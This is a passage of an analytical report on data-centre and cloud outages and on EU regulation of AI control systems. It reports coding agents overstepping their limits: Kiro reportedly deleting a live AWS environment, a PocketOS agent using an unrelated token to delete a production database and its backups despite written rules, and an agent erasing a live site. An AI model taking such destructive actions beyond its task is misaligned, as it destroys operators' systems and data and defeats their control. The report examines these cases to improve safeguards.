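Errors began at 11:48 PM Pacific time. By 12:38 AM, engineers had identified DynamoDB's DNS records as the source. At 1:15 AM, temporary fixes restored some internal tools needed for the rest of the recovery, which suggests that the tools depended on the failed service. The engineers restored all the DNS information at 2:25 AM, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded saved copies of the empty record.

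The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 PM, so the DNS fault accounted for less than a fifth of the 14.5 hours. The next failure was in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. Its management software holds a lease, a time-limited claim, on each physical server and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

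AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before 4:14 AM, when they limited incoming work and began restarting selected management machines to clear the queues. They had restored all the leases by 5:28 AM. AWS has since said it will build tests for this recovery process. Its existing tests had covered operation at scale, but evidently not a restart after so many leases had expired. A cooling plant could be in a similar position if its staff have never returned it to the old rules under a full load.

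A backlog of network settings then caused a third problem. New virtual machines came into service before their connections worked, so they alternately failed and passed automatic health checks, and the load balancers kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health-check system, which began to move traffic away from whole groups of data centres, including healthy equipment. The connection errors started at 5:30 AM, and AWS's monitoring detected them at 6:52 AM. Engineers turned off this automatic failover at 9:36 AM, after which capacity returned.

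AWS's planned limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once addresses this third problem. The limit would not have prevented the empty DNS record. To stop that from happening again, AWS promised to fix the timing fault and add protections against incorrect plans. In the meantime, it disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although the fault had struck only one region. This was sensible, because the same defect presumably existed everywhere. AWS does not say how staff kept the records up to date without the automation.

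Another backup also failed, and customers could not open support cases until 2:40 AM. The support system had switched to another region as designed, and it could bypass an internal account service that did not respond. But the service responded with invalid information, which blocked legitimate users. A cooling controller needs protection against the same kind of failure, since a plant that returns to fixed rules only when the controller stops responding may keep carrying out bad commands.

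### Cloudflare, November 2025: a fault that kept disappearing

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its products uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make the estimate. A database query regenerates this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes it across its whole network so that the product can keep up with new kinds of attack (Cloudflare, 2025). The query is ordinary fixed code, and nothing the model had learned contributed to the outage.

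At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, staff changed the database permissions to let users see details of more of its tables. The query had been written on the assumption that only one set of tables would be visible, so it now found a second set and added duplicate features to the file. The network software had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use, and the new file exceeded that limit. The software could not handle the error and crashed. Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size, but doubling roughly 60 features would not exceed 200, and Cloudflare does not explain the discrepancy.

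Nobody had edited the model, the query or the file by hand. The relevant entry was in the database's records, so an investigator who looked only at the bot product's change history might have found no recent change. An audit trail for a learning controller can have the same gap. If another team changes a sensor's units or name, the controller's own records may show only that its commands became strange.

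The fault was also intermittent at first, because staff were applying the permission change gradually across a cluster of database machines. Each time the query ran, it produced a bad file if the machine had the new permissions and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered when a good file arrived, and then failed again.

The errors sometimes cleared up on their own, which internal errors rarely do, so the engineers suspected a large attack like those Cloudflare had recently faced. The company's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, happened to go down as well, and some of the team took this as a sign that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. The pattern became clearer only when every database machine had the new permissions and every file was bad.

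The gradual release, normally a safeguard, therefore made the cause harder to find. Cloudflare had released the database change in stages, but the file the database produced reached the whole network within minutes. Sending each new file to a few machines first would have contained the damage. A record of which database machine had generated each file would also have helped engineers sort the good files from the bad and see what the bad ones had in common. Cloudflare does not say whether it kept such a record.

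The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them three minutes later. The team was not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the errors began. Engineers stopped the system from generating and distributing new files at 14:24, replaced them with an earlier version, and restarted the affected software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything was normal by 17:06.

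Cloudflare's engineers reduced the harm before they knew the cause, by letting two important services bypass the failing software at 13:05. The company later promised more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. It also said it would check the files its own systems generate as strictly as those that customers supply.

### A crash is easier to notice than a wrong answer

Cloudflare was running two versions of its network software at the time. The bad file made the newer version crash and return error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. Customers on that version who did not use the scores noticed nothing.

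A learning controller with a missing or corrupted input is more likely to keep producing setpoints than to stop suddenly. Those setpoints would probably be within its limits, and the plant would accept them. A sudden stop would at least trigger an alarm and return the plant to its sequence of operations.

Detailed error recording also slowed Cloudflare's network during the outage. The company's debugging systems automatically add information to unexpected errors, and there were so many errors that this took up too much processing power. Cloudflare has said it will prevent error reports from overwhelming its systems. An operator who wants the controller to log more when something goes wrong should therefore test that logging with many errors occurring at once.

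### When safer automation causes an outage

After the November outage, Cloudflare worked to make configuration changes safer, partly by automating risky manual steps. One of these steps was removing customers' blocks of internet addresses from the network on request. Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the new automated task for this job was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value empty. The address system therefore returned every block, and the task started to delete them all.

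An automated task at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 IP address blocks that customers had brought to the company, or about 22 a minute, before an engineer identified the task and shut it down after 50 minutes. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. Assuming a steady rate, a breaker set to trip at 50 withdrawals would have stopped the task in under two and a half minutes, even if nobody had yet understood the bug.

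The engineers had tested the process a customer would follow to remove a block, but not the case in which the task ran by itself and changed customer data without a request. This mistake is easy to make when automating a manual job, because the old tests were designed for a person who starts each change and would notice a list of 4,306 items where there should be a few.

Recovery took more than four additional hours. Some customers could restore their addresses themselves, but around 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers had to rebuild these and send them to every machine. Cloudflare was still developing snapshots that would let it return quickly to an earlier state. Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the safety programme was complete.

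### The Kiro dispute

The third case concerns AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, a summary of that report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval.

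Amazon rejects this account. It attributes the event to user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can use), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The company told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default. It described AI's involvement as a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

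Amazon also says the event was brief and affected only one service in one of its 39 regions. It says the event did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and that no customers contacted AWS about it. Amazon has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second incident. Several employees told the *Financial Times* that there was one, involving Q Developer, another Amazon tool. One senior employee described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder also reports the company saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if an internal system failed, but neither confirms that one did.

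Much less is known about this case than about the other two. AWS wrote an internal report but has not published it. Nobody has said publicly when staff noticed the deletion, how long they took to find the cause, or whether rebuilding the system took most of the 13 hours. Amazon has not said whether the engineer had changed Kiro's default setting, so it is unclear whether anyone had a chance to refuse the deletion.

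### Inherited permissions

If the *Financial Times* is right about how AWS set up its tools, the agent inherited the engineer's permissions. This is convenient because the agent can do whatever the engineer could ask it to do, but engineers often have more permissions than a given task requires, for example so that they can deal with emergencies. A person may have permission to delete a live system for years without using it, while an agent working on a small repair can treat deletion as one more option.

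Inherited permissions also weaken the audit trail. If the agent acts through the engineer's account, the log may record the deletion as the engineer's, and investigators then need other evidence to establish what the engineer asked for. Giving the agent a separate account, with only the permissions the task needs, would solve both problems, provided the agent cannot gain broader access.

A later case shows why that condition matters. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of its founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token, a kind of digital key, unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have intervened.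 The latest backups were in the same volume, and the most recent one the company could recover was three months old.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the token was intended for a limited function but had broad permissions, and that the cloud provider's system did not ask for confirmation. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, which the agent later listed in what Crane called a confession. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as are other explanations from language models. But the incident does show that written rules could not stop the deletion and that a token with narrower permissions could have.

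### Access failure or failure of judgement?

Amazon presents the Cost Explorer event as an access problem, while the *Financial Times* report implies that the agent also made a poor decision. An investigator with all the records could test both claims.

| Evidence | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The permissions that AWS had approved for the role, and those in force that day | Would the intended limits have blocked the deletion? |
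| The engineer's instructions | Did anyone ask for the system to be rebuilt? |
| Everything the agent had read before it acted | Could it have known that customers were using the system? |
| The state of the system beforehand | Would a smaller repair have worked? |
| Kiro's settings and any request for approval | Did a person see the deletion and agree to it? |
| Repeated runs of the same task in an isolated copy | How often does the agent choose deletion? |

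The first row tests Amazon's explanation. If the role should have prevented the deletion but did not, access control failed. If the approved permissions would have allowed the deletion anyway, the misconfiguration cannot explain why it went ahead.

The other rows mostly concern the agent's judgement. If the engineer asked for a minor repair, the agent had read that the system was live, and restarting one component would have been enough, then deleting everything was a bad decision, whatever permissions the agent had. If the engineer had asked for a rebuild, or had reviewed and approved the deletion, much of the responsibility would be the engineer's.

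The agent may also have had false information. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and erased the live site instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev said he had relied on the agent too much by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. In such a case, an investigator has to ask whether a competent engineer with the same information would have noticed the mistake.

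Repeated runs would be especially useful because an agent can act differently each time. Investigators would need the same model version, instructions and data. If the agent deleted the system in 40 of 100 runs, its behaviour in December would look predictable. If it never did so, they would have to consider whether the test had left out something from the original situation. They could also compare the agent with several engineers given the same task, which neither Amazon nor its critics have published.

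Both explanations can be true, because this kind of outage requires both a bad choice and the permissions to carry it out. In a hypothetical case, an agent chooses a needless deletion in one of every 200 repairs, and one role in 20 is broad enough to allow it. If the two are independent, one repair in 4,000 causes an outage, and halving either rate would halve the number of outages. Amazon may therefore be right that a role with the correct permissions would have prevented the event. That would not show that the agent acted sensibly, and a better agent might also have prevented it.

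Amazon is right that any tool given the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem, but it doesn't consider how likely each tool or person is to use the excess permission. The label "user error" also explains little. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that 92% of 220 respondents to an Uptime Institute survey thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. The report generally treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because a bad update may result from a software defect, a wrong change or poor testing.

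The Decoder argues that adding peer review only after the incident is hard to reconcile with a simple case of user error. Peer review is reasonable under either explanation, since a second person might notice an overly broad role or an unwise deletion. But if colleagues review only who gets access to live systems, an agent with properly approved access could still make a bad change, and someone would have to review the change itself to catch it.

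### Has a learning cooling controller caused an outage?

No operator appears to have publicly attributed an outage to a cooling controller that learns, although a limited search could easily have missed one. The nearest documented case is an AWS failure in Tokyo on 23 August 2019. AWS, quoted in Tech Monitor, said the system involved was used to "control and optimize" cooling equipment. AWS did not say that the system learned, and the fault was in the system's communications.

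The Tokyo control system ran on several computers so that one could take over from another. During a takeover, the new computer had to exchange information with other control systems and the cooling equipment to learn the building's current state. A bug in a supplier's code caused far too many of these exchanges, and the control system stopped responding. Several redundant cooling systems then failed in parts of the site.

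Staff had lost control of the cooling plant and most of their view of it. They had to investigate and reset the equipment by hand, and found that some of the small industrial computers that operate the air handling units had also stopped responding. Servers began shutting down at 8:36 PM Pacific time and the chillers were back at 11:21 PM, according to the AWS status message reproduced in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*. Some hardware never recovered from the heat and loss of power. AWS disabled the type of failover that had triggered the bug and trained local staff to recognise and fix the problem.

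This case supports the earlier argument for keeping local controls and people on site. But an override is of little use if staff need the failed system to see the temperatures, so a site with a learning controller should also have some gauges and alarms that work without it.

Cooling failures have been common enough in 2026. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) lists major outages from a tracker run by Control Plane, including these four:

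| Date in 2026 | Site | Duration | Cause given by the tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 February | Microsoft, West US | 20 h 26 min | Power or cooling failure |
| 7–8 May | AWS, Northern Virginia | 21 h 30 min until most services recovered | Thermal event and power loss |
| 29–30 May | Microsoft, West US 2 | 22 h 6 min | Lightning-related voltage fluctuations that affected cooling |
| 15–16 July | Google, Netherlands | 14 h 55 min | Power or cooling failure |

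Google Cloud (2026) traced the July outage to a three-millisecond drop in supply voltage, after which a protective breaker operated. AWS said of the May outage in Virginia that it was bringing more cooling capacity online, but Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures*, which quotes the statement, gives no cause for the loss of cooling.

Simple automation can also fail at a critical moment. Google Cloud (2026) reports that when a London data centre lost power in October 2026, a fault in an industrial controller prevented the emergency generators from taking over, and the batteries carried the load until they ran out. Human error can cause outages without any software fault. Donnellan and colleagues list an 11-hour outage in late 2025 that followed a procedural error during cooling system maintenance and disrupted trading at the exchange operator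 CME.

A learning controller could make such an outage worse without being mentioned in the published explanation. If the controller had already used up the plant's temperature margin to save energy, the servers would overheat sooner after lightning stopped the chillers, but the published cause would still be lightning. No evidence shows that this happened in any of the four cases, but a report that names only the trigger is not enough to rule it out.

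### What the public incident record lacks

It is therefore difficult to say whether learning controllers have a good safety record or whether their failures have gone unpublished. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of public outage reports as "poor". They collected 122 such reports for 2025, mostly about large interruptions to consumer services, and in some cases the cause was never disclosed. Uptime's most accurate source is a database of incidents that its members share under a nondisclosure agreement, so outsiders cannot use it to check a particular operator or product.

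That database also contains many near misses, which would be the most informative events for judging a learning controller. If a plant returns to its old rules five times in a month and the servers never overheat, the fallback has worked and customers notice nothing. But the controller may still be unfit for the plant, and the operator and the supplier might be the only ones who know.

Companies also decide which outages deserve a detailed public account. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. In July 2026, its list of 18 summaries, covering 2011 to 2025, still had no entry for Cost Explorer or for the overheating in Virginia. The Cost Explorer event was probably too small to qualify. But other operators could learn more from a small event in which an AI agent deleted a live system than from a large one caused by a broken cable.

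The categories in public outage lists are too broad to identify automated changes. The Control Plane tracker lists the cause of an outage of almost 12 hours at Microsoft in April 2026 as "software bug or automation failure", which could cover almost anything discussed in this section. The category "power or cooling failure" does not separate power plant from cooling plant. The lists usually do not record whether software changed a setting, whether that software learned from data, or whether the fallback worked.

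Early explanations can also be incomplete. Financial Express reported that Microsoft had attributed a worldwide email outage on 12 November 2026 to server issues. About a week later, CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) listed a hidden software defect, a surge of traffic from an automatic failover and some offline gateway capacity. Anyone who classified the outage from the first explanation would have missed automation's role.

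Even a detailed outage report may contain basic inconsistencies. Cloudflare's report on its February 2026 outage gives the length as six hours and seven minutes, but the start and end times in its timeline are five hours and seven minutes apart. An independent investigator with the original logs could quickly establish the correct length.

Internal reports may also be unreliable if people can revise them without trace. Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 about a series of outages on its shopping website and app. According to Nolan, a document prepared for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient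 finding. A protected revision history, with the author and reason for each change, would help an auditor find out which.

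## When does the EU AI Act apply to these systems?

The EU's AI Act requires operators of "high-risk" AI systems to log automated changes and report serious failures, which would give outside investigators better evidence. Control software in a data centre is high-risk if it is an AI system, is used in critical digital infrastructure and counts as a "safety component". Software that only saves energy will usually not count as a safety component. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

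The most detailed guide to these conditions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The Commission had not published a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Even a final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The draft also predates the July amendment, which changed the definition of a safety component.

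### Is it an AI system?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, includes the Article 3 definition of an AI system. Such a system operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. BCOOLER would clearly qualify. The definition says a system "may" adapt after deployment, so it covers a neural network that is never retrained as well as one that learns every night.

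Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover PID loops, NVIDIA's leak responses or the DNS automation behind the AWS outage of October 2025, however much damage they can do. The scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve produced for Google is harder to classify, because it runs as ordinary fixed code but no person devised it.

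### Is the site critical digital infrastructure?

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers safety components that help to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and utilities such as water and electricity. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, an EU law on protecting essential services. Those services include data centres, cloud computing, DNS and content delivery networks.

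In the European Commission's view, software falls into this category only if its operator offers such a service and a national government has identified that operator as a critical entity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same software is outside the category when an operator without that status uses it. Different legal duties could therefore apply to two identical cooling plants with identical controllers. A supplier may not know which of its customers have the status, because they don't have to disclose it. The draft suggests that these customers can ask for compliance in their purchasing documents without giving the reason.

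A court might not accept this condition, because the underlying definition covers facilities, equipment and networks that are necessary for an essential service. A data centre could meet that definition even if no government has identified its operator.

### Is it a safety component?

Under the July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them.

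The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A supplier that advertises an energy optimiser as protection against heat damage could therefore make it a safety component. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

The amendment also added two rules to Article 6 that affect optimisers. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, but it becomes one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition in Article 3 also mentions property, but this exception does not, so lawyers could argue either way about a faulty optimiser that destroyed servers without putting anyone at risk. Cooling failures can permanently damage hardware, as the AWS failure in Tokyo did.

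The Commission's draft is narrower for critical infrastructure. A component must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity by detecting danger, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. Software that optimises efficiency or cost does not qualify, nor does software that optimises a network or predicts its load. The draft's example for data centres, taken from recital 55 of the Act, is fire alarm control in cloud computing centres, which protects both the building and the people inside.

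The draft's chapter on regulated products gives more weight to the consequences of failure. The European Commission says that software that makes household gas appliances burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is to save energy. Software that optimises a home's heating schedule is not a safety component if a failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. The Commission wrote this chapter for products such as lifts and pressure equipment, so its reasoning may not apply to data centres. However, the new exception in Article 6 is not limited to products, and the final guidelines will have to explain how it applies to infrastructure.

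An operator can't avoid the high-risk category simply by having a person approve each action, because human oversight is a duty that follows from classification under the draft. A backup system is more likely to help, because assessors are meant to consider whether a redundant system that directly protects the infrastructure could prevent the harm. An operator whose plant has independent temperature cut-outs and a tested sequence of operations can argue more strongly that its learning controller is not a safety component. If the cut-outs and sequence follow fixed rules, they are not AI systems, so the high-risk duties might not apply to anything in the plant.

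### Applying the test

The table assumes that a government has identified the operator as a critical entity.

| System | AI system? | Safety component? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm controller that uses AI | Yes | Yes | High-risk |
| Energy optimiser such as BCOOLER | Yes | No, unless its failure would endanger people | Probably not high-risk |
| AI that starts reserve cooling to prevent heat damage | Yes | Probably, because protection is its purpose | Probably high-risk, but less certain if there is an independent backup |
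| Traffic planner with fixed rules, such as AWS's | Probably not | Not relevant | Probably outside the Act |
| Traffic planner that learns | Yes | Probably not, because it optimises a network | Probably not high-risk |
| Operations agent | Yes | Depends on its tasks and how the provider describes them | Uncertain |

BCOOLER also tries to keep the water at or below 45°F, so one could argue that it does more than optimise. But the plant is also protected by the local control system, which checks BCOOLER's commands, and by the old rules, which take over after a serious breach. The argument is stronger at a liquid-cooled AI site where the operator runs warmer water because the controller suppresses temperature spikes. If the fallback could not handle a spike on its own, the controller would be part of the site's protection, even if the supplier sold it to save energy.

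The Commission's road traffic examples suggest that what the software does matters. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while software that only analyses traffic flow is not. Adjusting the lights can also be a form of optimisation, but a mistake could cause a collision. A cooling controller that writes its own setpoints is closer to the high-risk category than one that only gives advice, although an overheated server is much less dangerous than a collision.

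The European Commission's website gives two examples of AI that detects anomalies in electricity grid data. The Commission treats the system as high-risk where it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but finds no direct safety function where a human operator checks the anomalies. This distinction is hard to reconcile with the principle that human involvement does not change the classification. An operator whose software detects anomalies in a cooling plant could find support in these examples for classifying it as high-risk or not.

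An operations agent is the least certain case because its tasks can vary widely. An agent that drafts fault reports is unlikely to be high-risk, but the same agent could be if the operator let it control fire suppression. The draft treats linked agents as one system when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, so an operator can't avoid the rules by splitting detection and shutdown between two agents. If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will consider those uses part of the agent's intended purpose.

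### Provider and deployer

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls | Keep the logs it controls |
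| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to act |
| Monitoring | Collect and review experience from the system's use | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and suspend use if necessary |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the authorities | Inform the provider first, then others including the authorities |
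| Substantial modification | Assess the system again | Take on the provider's duties if it makes the modification |

If a data centre operator buys a controller, the supplier is normally the provider and the operator is the deployer. An operator that builds its own controller is both, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the operator's own use. The operator would also be the provider if it hired a contractor to write the software and ran it under its own name.

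An operator that buys a controller can later become its provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if an operator buys an energy optimiser and then relies on it for emergency cooling, the operator becomes responsible for showing that the optimiser meets the high-risk requirements, although the original provider may hold most of the information needed. The amended Act requires the original provider to supply documents, disclose known failure modes and give technical access. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in its documentation that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

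### Logs and oversight

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the deployer monitor the system (Springlex, *Article 12 Record-keeping*). The Act does not list the fields that a cooling controller should record. A log without model versions would be hard to defend, but a provider might argue that it can leave out random seeds, which an auditor needs to replay exploratory actions.

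Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Deployers have the same minimum. Six months is short for a cooling plant, because an operator could delete the records of a July heatwave in January and have nothing to compare with the next summer. Replay records are small, so storage costs are a poor reason to delete them so soon.

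Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its outputs and bring it to a safe stop. In a cooling plant, a safe stop means returning to the sequence of operations, since switching off the pumps would be dangerous. The Act does not require a person to approve every action. The people overseeing the system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning alone did not protect most students in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues.

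The reporting duty may also produce fewer public lessons than expected. The Act counts death and serious harm to health or property as serious incidents, but it counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is "serious and irreversible". AWS's October 2025 outage was serious, but engineers reversed it. If a high-risk AI system caused a similar outage, its provider could argue that the disruption alone did not require a report.

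### Learning after deployment

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs. This risk is relevant to BCOOLER, whose engineers trained it only on data from periods when it controlled the plant. If such a controller wrongly avoids a setting, it gathers little evidence that could correct the mistake. Exploration and comparison with a frozen model can both help.

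Under the Act, retraining counts as a substantial modification only if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, and the provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original conformity assessment (the process of showing that a system meets the requirements). If a system continues to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

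Suppose a controller qualifies as high-risk and its documentation describes nightly retraining with fixed limits and tests. A new model that passes those tests is a planned change. If engineers raise the maximum water temperature from 45 to 50°F, which the documentation does not cover, they have to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. If it might not, the change is probably substantial and the provider must repeat the conformity assessment.

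This resembles the advance approval that the FDA offers for medical devices, but with much less outside scrutiny. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the company that wants to retrain the controller also writes the plan and decides whether it is good enough. A national authority can investigate later, but no regulator has to approve the plan first.

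### When do the duties start?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them through an amendment published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, which took effect three days later. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an update of October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

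Systems already in service before the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling others with the same design. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment does not explain how this exemption applies to a controller that retrains itself. A provider could argue that new weights leave the design unchanged if the model structure, objective and limits stay the same. On that reading, a safety controller installed in November 2027 could remain exempt for years while its behaviour changed every night. A regulator might answer that the learned weights are part of the design. The final guidelines could usefully settle this.

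Providers and deployers of both energy optimisers and high-risk systems must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with their systems, although they need not guarantee any particular level.

### Should the category be broader?

The main argument for a narrow reading is that the high-risk duties are expensive and should apply only where people or property are in danger. Lawmakers amended the definition because they feared the old wording would cover too many systems. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. If every cooling optimiser needed a full assessment, some operators would probably keep less efficient fixed rules, perhaps with little gain in safety if the plant already had independent protection. Other EU laws, including the NIS2 Directive on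 cybersecurity, also deal with the resilience of data centres.

But an optimiser that nobody has labelled as safety equipment can still cause an outage, as the AWS cooling failure in Tokyo suggests. The Commission gives disruption of social and economic life as one reason for regulating critical infrastructure. A test based on direct physical protection leaves out much of that risk, because a cloud outage can disrupt hospitals and payments without damaging any servers.

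The narrow reading fits the current wording better, since the Act defines safety components by danger to people or property and does not mention continuity of service. Extending the rules to every optimiser that could interrupt a service would probably require a change in the law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission noted proposals to cover systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure in a review published on 22 May 2026. The Commission decided that amending the list was premature but said it would monitor the issue. For now, operators who want this level of logging and control for an energy optimiser will usually have to negotiate it with the supplier.

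## What do resilience rules, audit standards and supplier contracts require?

Several laws and audit standards apply to a data centre's control software whether or not it counts as AI, and an operator can build on them when negotiating with a supplier. In the EU, the most important is the NIS2 Directive, which requires providers of essential digital services to manage risks to their systems and report serious incidents. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets out the details for data centre, cloud, DNS and content delivery providers, and applies directly in every member state. Although NIS2 is a cybersecurity law, the regulation also covers system failures and human error, and names overheating as a risk to availability. The rules for data centre services exclude sites that a company runs only for its own use, but the company may fall under NIS2 for other reasons.

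### Changes and logs under NIS2

Operators must apply change management to releases, modifications and emergency changes of any hardware or software in operation, and to configuration changes. They must document these changes and, depending on their risk assessment, test them and assess their likely impact before making them. If an emergency prevents operators from following this procedure, they must record the result of the change and explain why.

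The regulation does not specify whether a setpoint written by software is a change in configuration. If it were, staff would have to assess thousands of changes every day before they took effect. It is more practical to treat setpoints as normal operation within an approved configuration, and to apply change management to the limits, the objective, the software and the model. On this reading, nightly retraining probably counts as a modification, because new weights change how the running software behaves. The rule does not require a person to run the tests, so an automatic test before release could satisfy it if the operator keeps the results. A national authority might take a different view.

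The European Commission also lists 12 kinds of record that logs should include "where appropriate". Four of them matter most for a learning controller.

| Record in the regulation | What it could capture at a cooling plant |
|---|---|
| Activities of administrative accounts | Commands that the controller sends through a privileged account |
| Changes to critical configuration files | An edit to a temperature limit |
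| Starting, stopping and pausing of logs | An hour in which nobody recorded the controller's commands |
| Environmental events | Overheating in a server hall |

Operators must protect logs from unauthorised changes, back them up and, as far as feasible, synchronise the clocks of all their systems. They choose how long to keep the logs. None of the 12 items covers the model version or the readings and reasons behind a decision, so an operator could comply fully and still be unable to replay any command. However, an operator who decides that an item is not appropriate must document the reasoning, which an auditor can then ask to see.

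Another rule could affect where the controller runs. It allows operators to let a service provider connect to their network only after an authorisation request and for a set time, "such as the duration of a maintenance operation". A controller in the supplier's cloud that sends commands every five minutes needs a permanent connection. The example suggests a much shorter period than a year, though the operator could argue that a year is a set time. Running the model on site and letting the supplier connect only to deliver updates would fit the rule better, and the controller would also keep working if the internet connection failed.

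Recovery rules require operators to test their backups and redundant systems regularly. The tests must cover the knowledge staff need for a recovery as well as the equipment. Running the data centre for a day on its fallback, the old sequence of operations, with the usual shift in charge would be good evidence that both are adequate.

### When does a failure have to be reported?

NIS2 requires an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later. The European Commission sets different thresholds for different services, including these three:

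| Service | Complete outage | Partial outage |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Any length | More than one hour |
| Cloud computing | More than 30 minutes | More than one hour for over 5% of the service's EU users, or over 1 million if that is fewer |
| DNS | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than one hour |

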